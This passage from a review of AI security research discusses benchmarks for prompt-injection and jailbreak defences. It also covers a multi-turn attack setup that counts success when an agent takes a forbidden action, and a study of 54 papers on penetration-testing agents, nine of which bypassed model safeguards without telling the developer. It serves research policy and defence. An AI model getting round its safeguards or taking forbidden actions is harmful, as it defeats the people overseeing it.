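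Hossain and colleagues want a common classification of weaknesses, shared metrics that include false alarms, and a standard procedure for comparing defences. They also want researchers to prioritise agents that use tools or run code over the next one or two years. They note that prompt injection and jailbreaking had benchmarks before agents did, and that research concentrated on those two topics. Benchmarks may therefore influence what researchers study, but nobody has shown that a new one would draw more researchers to defence than to attack.

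Rando and colleagues suggest that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding, so that reviewers can judge it accordingly. For papers that aim to advance understanding, they recommend small, precisely defined problems. A multi-turn version might give the attacker ten messages and a fixed set of tools, and count the attack as successful only if the agent takes one specific forbidden action. The history of image classifiers suggests that such problems do attract defence research, but that the approach has limits, since after more than a decade nobody has found a complete defence against tiny pixel changes.

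Another possibility is to make attack researchers do more for defenders. In 2026, six security conferences could reject papers that broke their ethics rules. USENIX Security requires authors to describe how they reduced possible harms or to list those that remain. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined what authors did before most of these rules applied, using 54 papers on language-model agents that carry out penetration tests, which are attacks meant to find weaknesses in computer systems.

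Of these papers, 57% recognised that criminals could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricted access to the code or specific advice on stopping such agents. Nine papers described bypassing a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's developer. Papers that recognised the danger more often offered defenders at least general advice than those that did not (52% compared with 9%). They also reported concrete countermeasures more often (23% compared with 4%), but that difference could be due to chance.

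Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close this gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by discussing possible harms. They recommend that conferences explicitly ask authors to advise defenders and disclose the safeguards they bypassed. Dralle and Stock, who interviewed people about ethics policies at the four leading security conferences, find little empirical evidence on whether such measures work.

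USENIX Security requires authors to address mitigations and AsiaCCS does not, so comparing them could help show whether the rule leads attack papers to offer more countermeasures. Suppose the share of attack papers with a concrete countermeasure rose from 15% to 40% at USENIX Security and from 15% to 25% at AsiaCCS. The rule might then account for about 15 of the 25 percentage points gained at USENIX Security, if the share would otherwise have risen equally at both. This would show only that attack papers had become more useful to defenders. To show whether more people had started to work on defences, the conferences would have to publish how many attack and defence papers they receive and accept.
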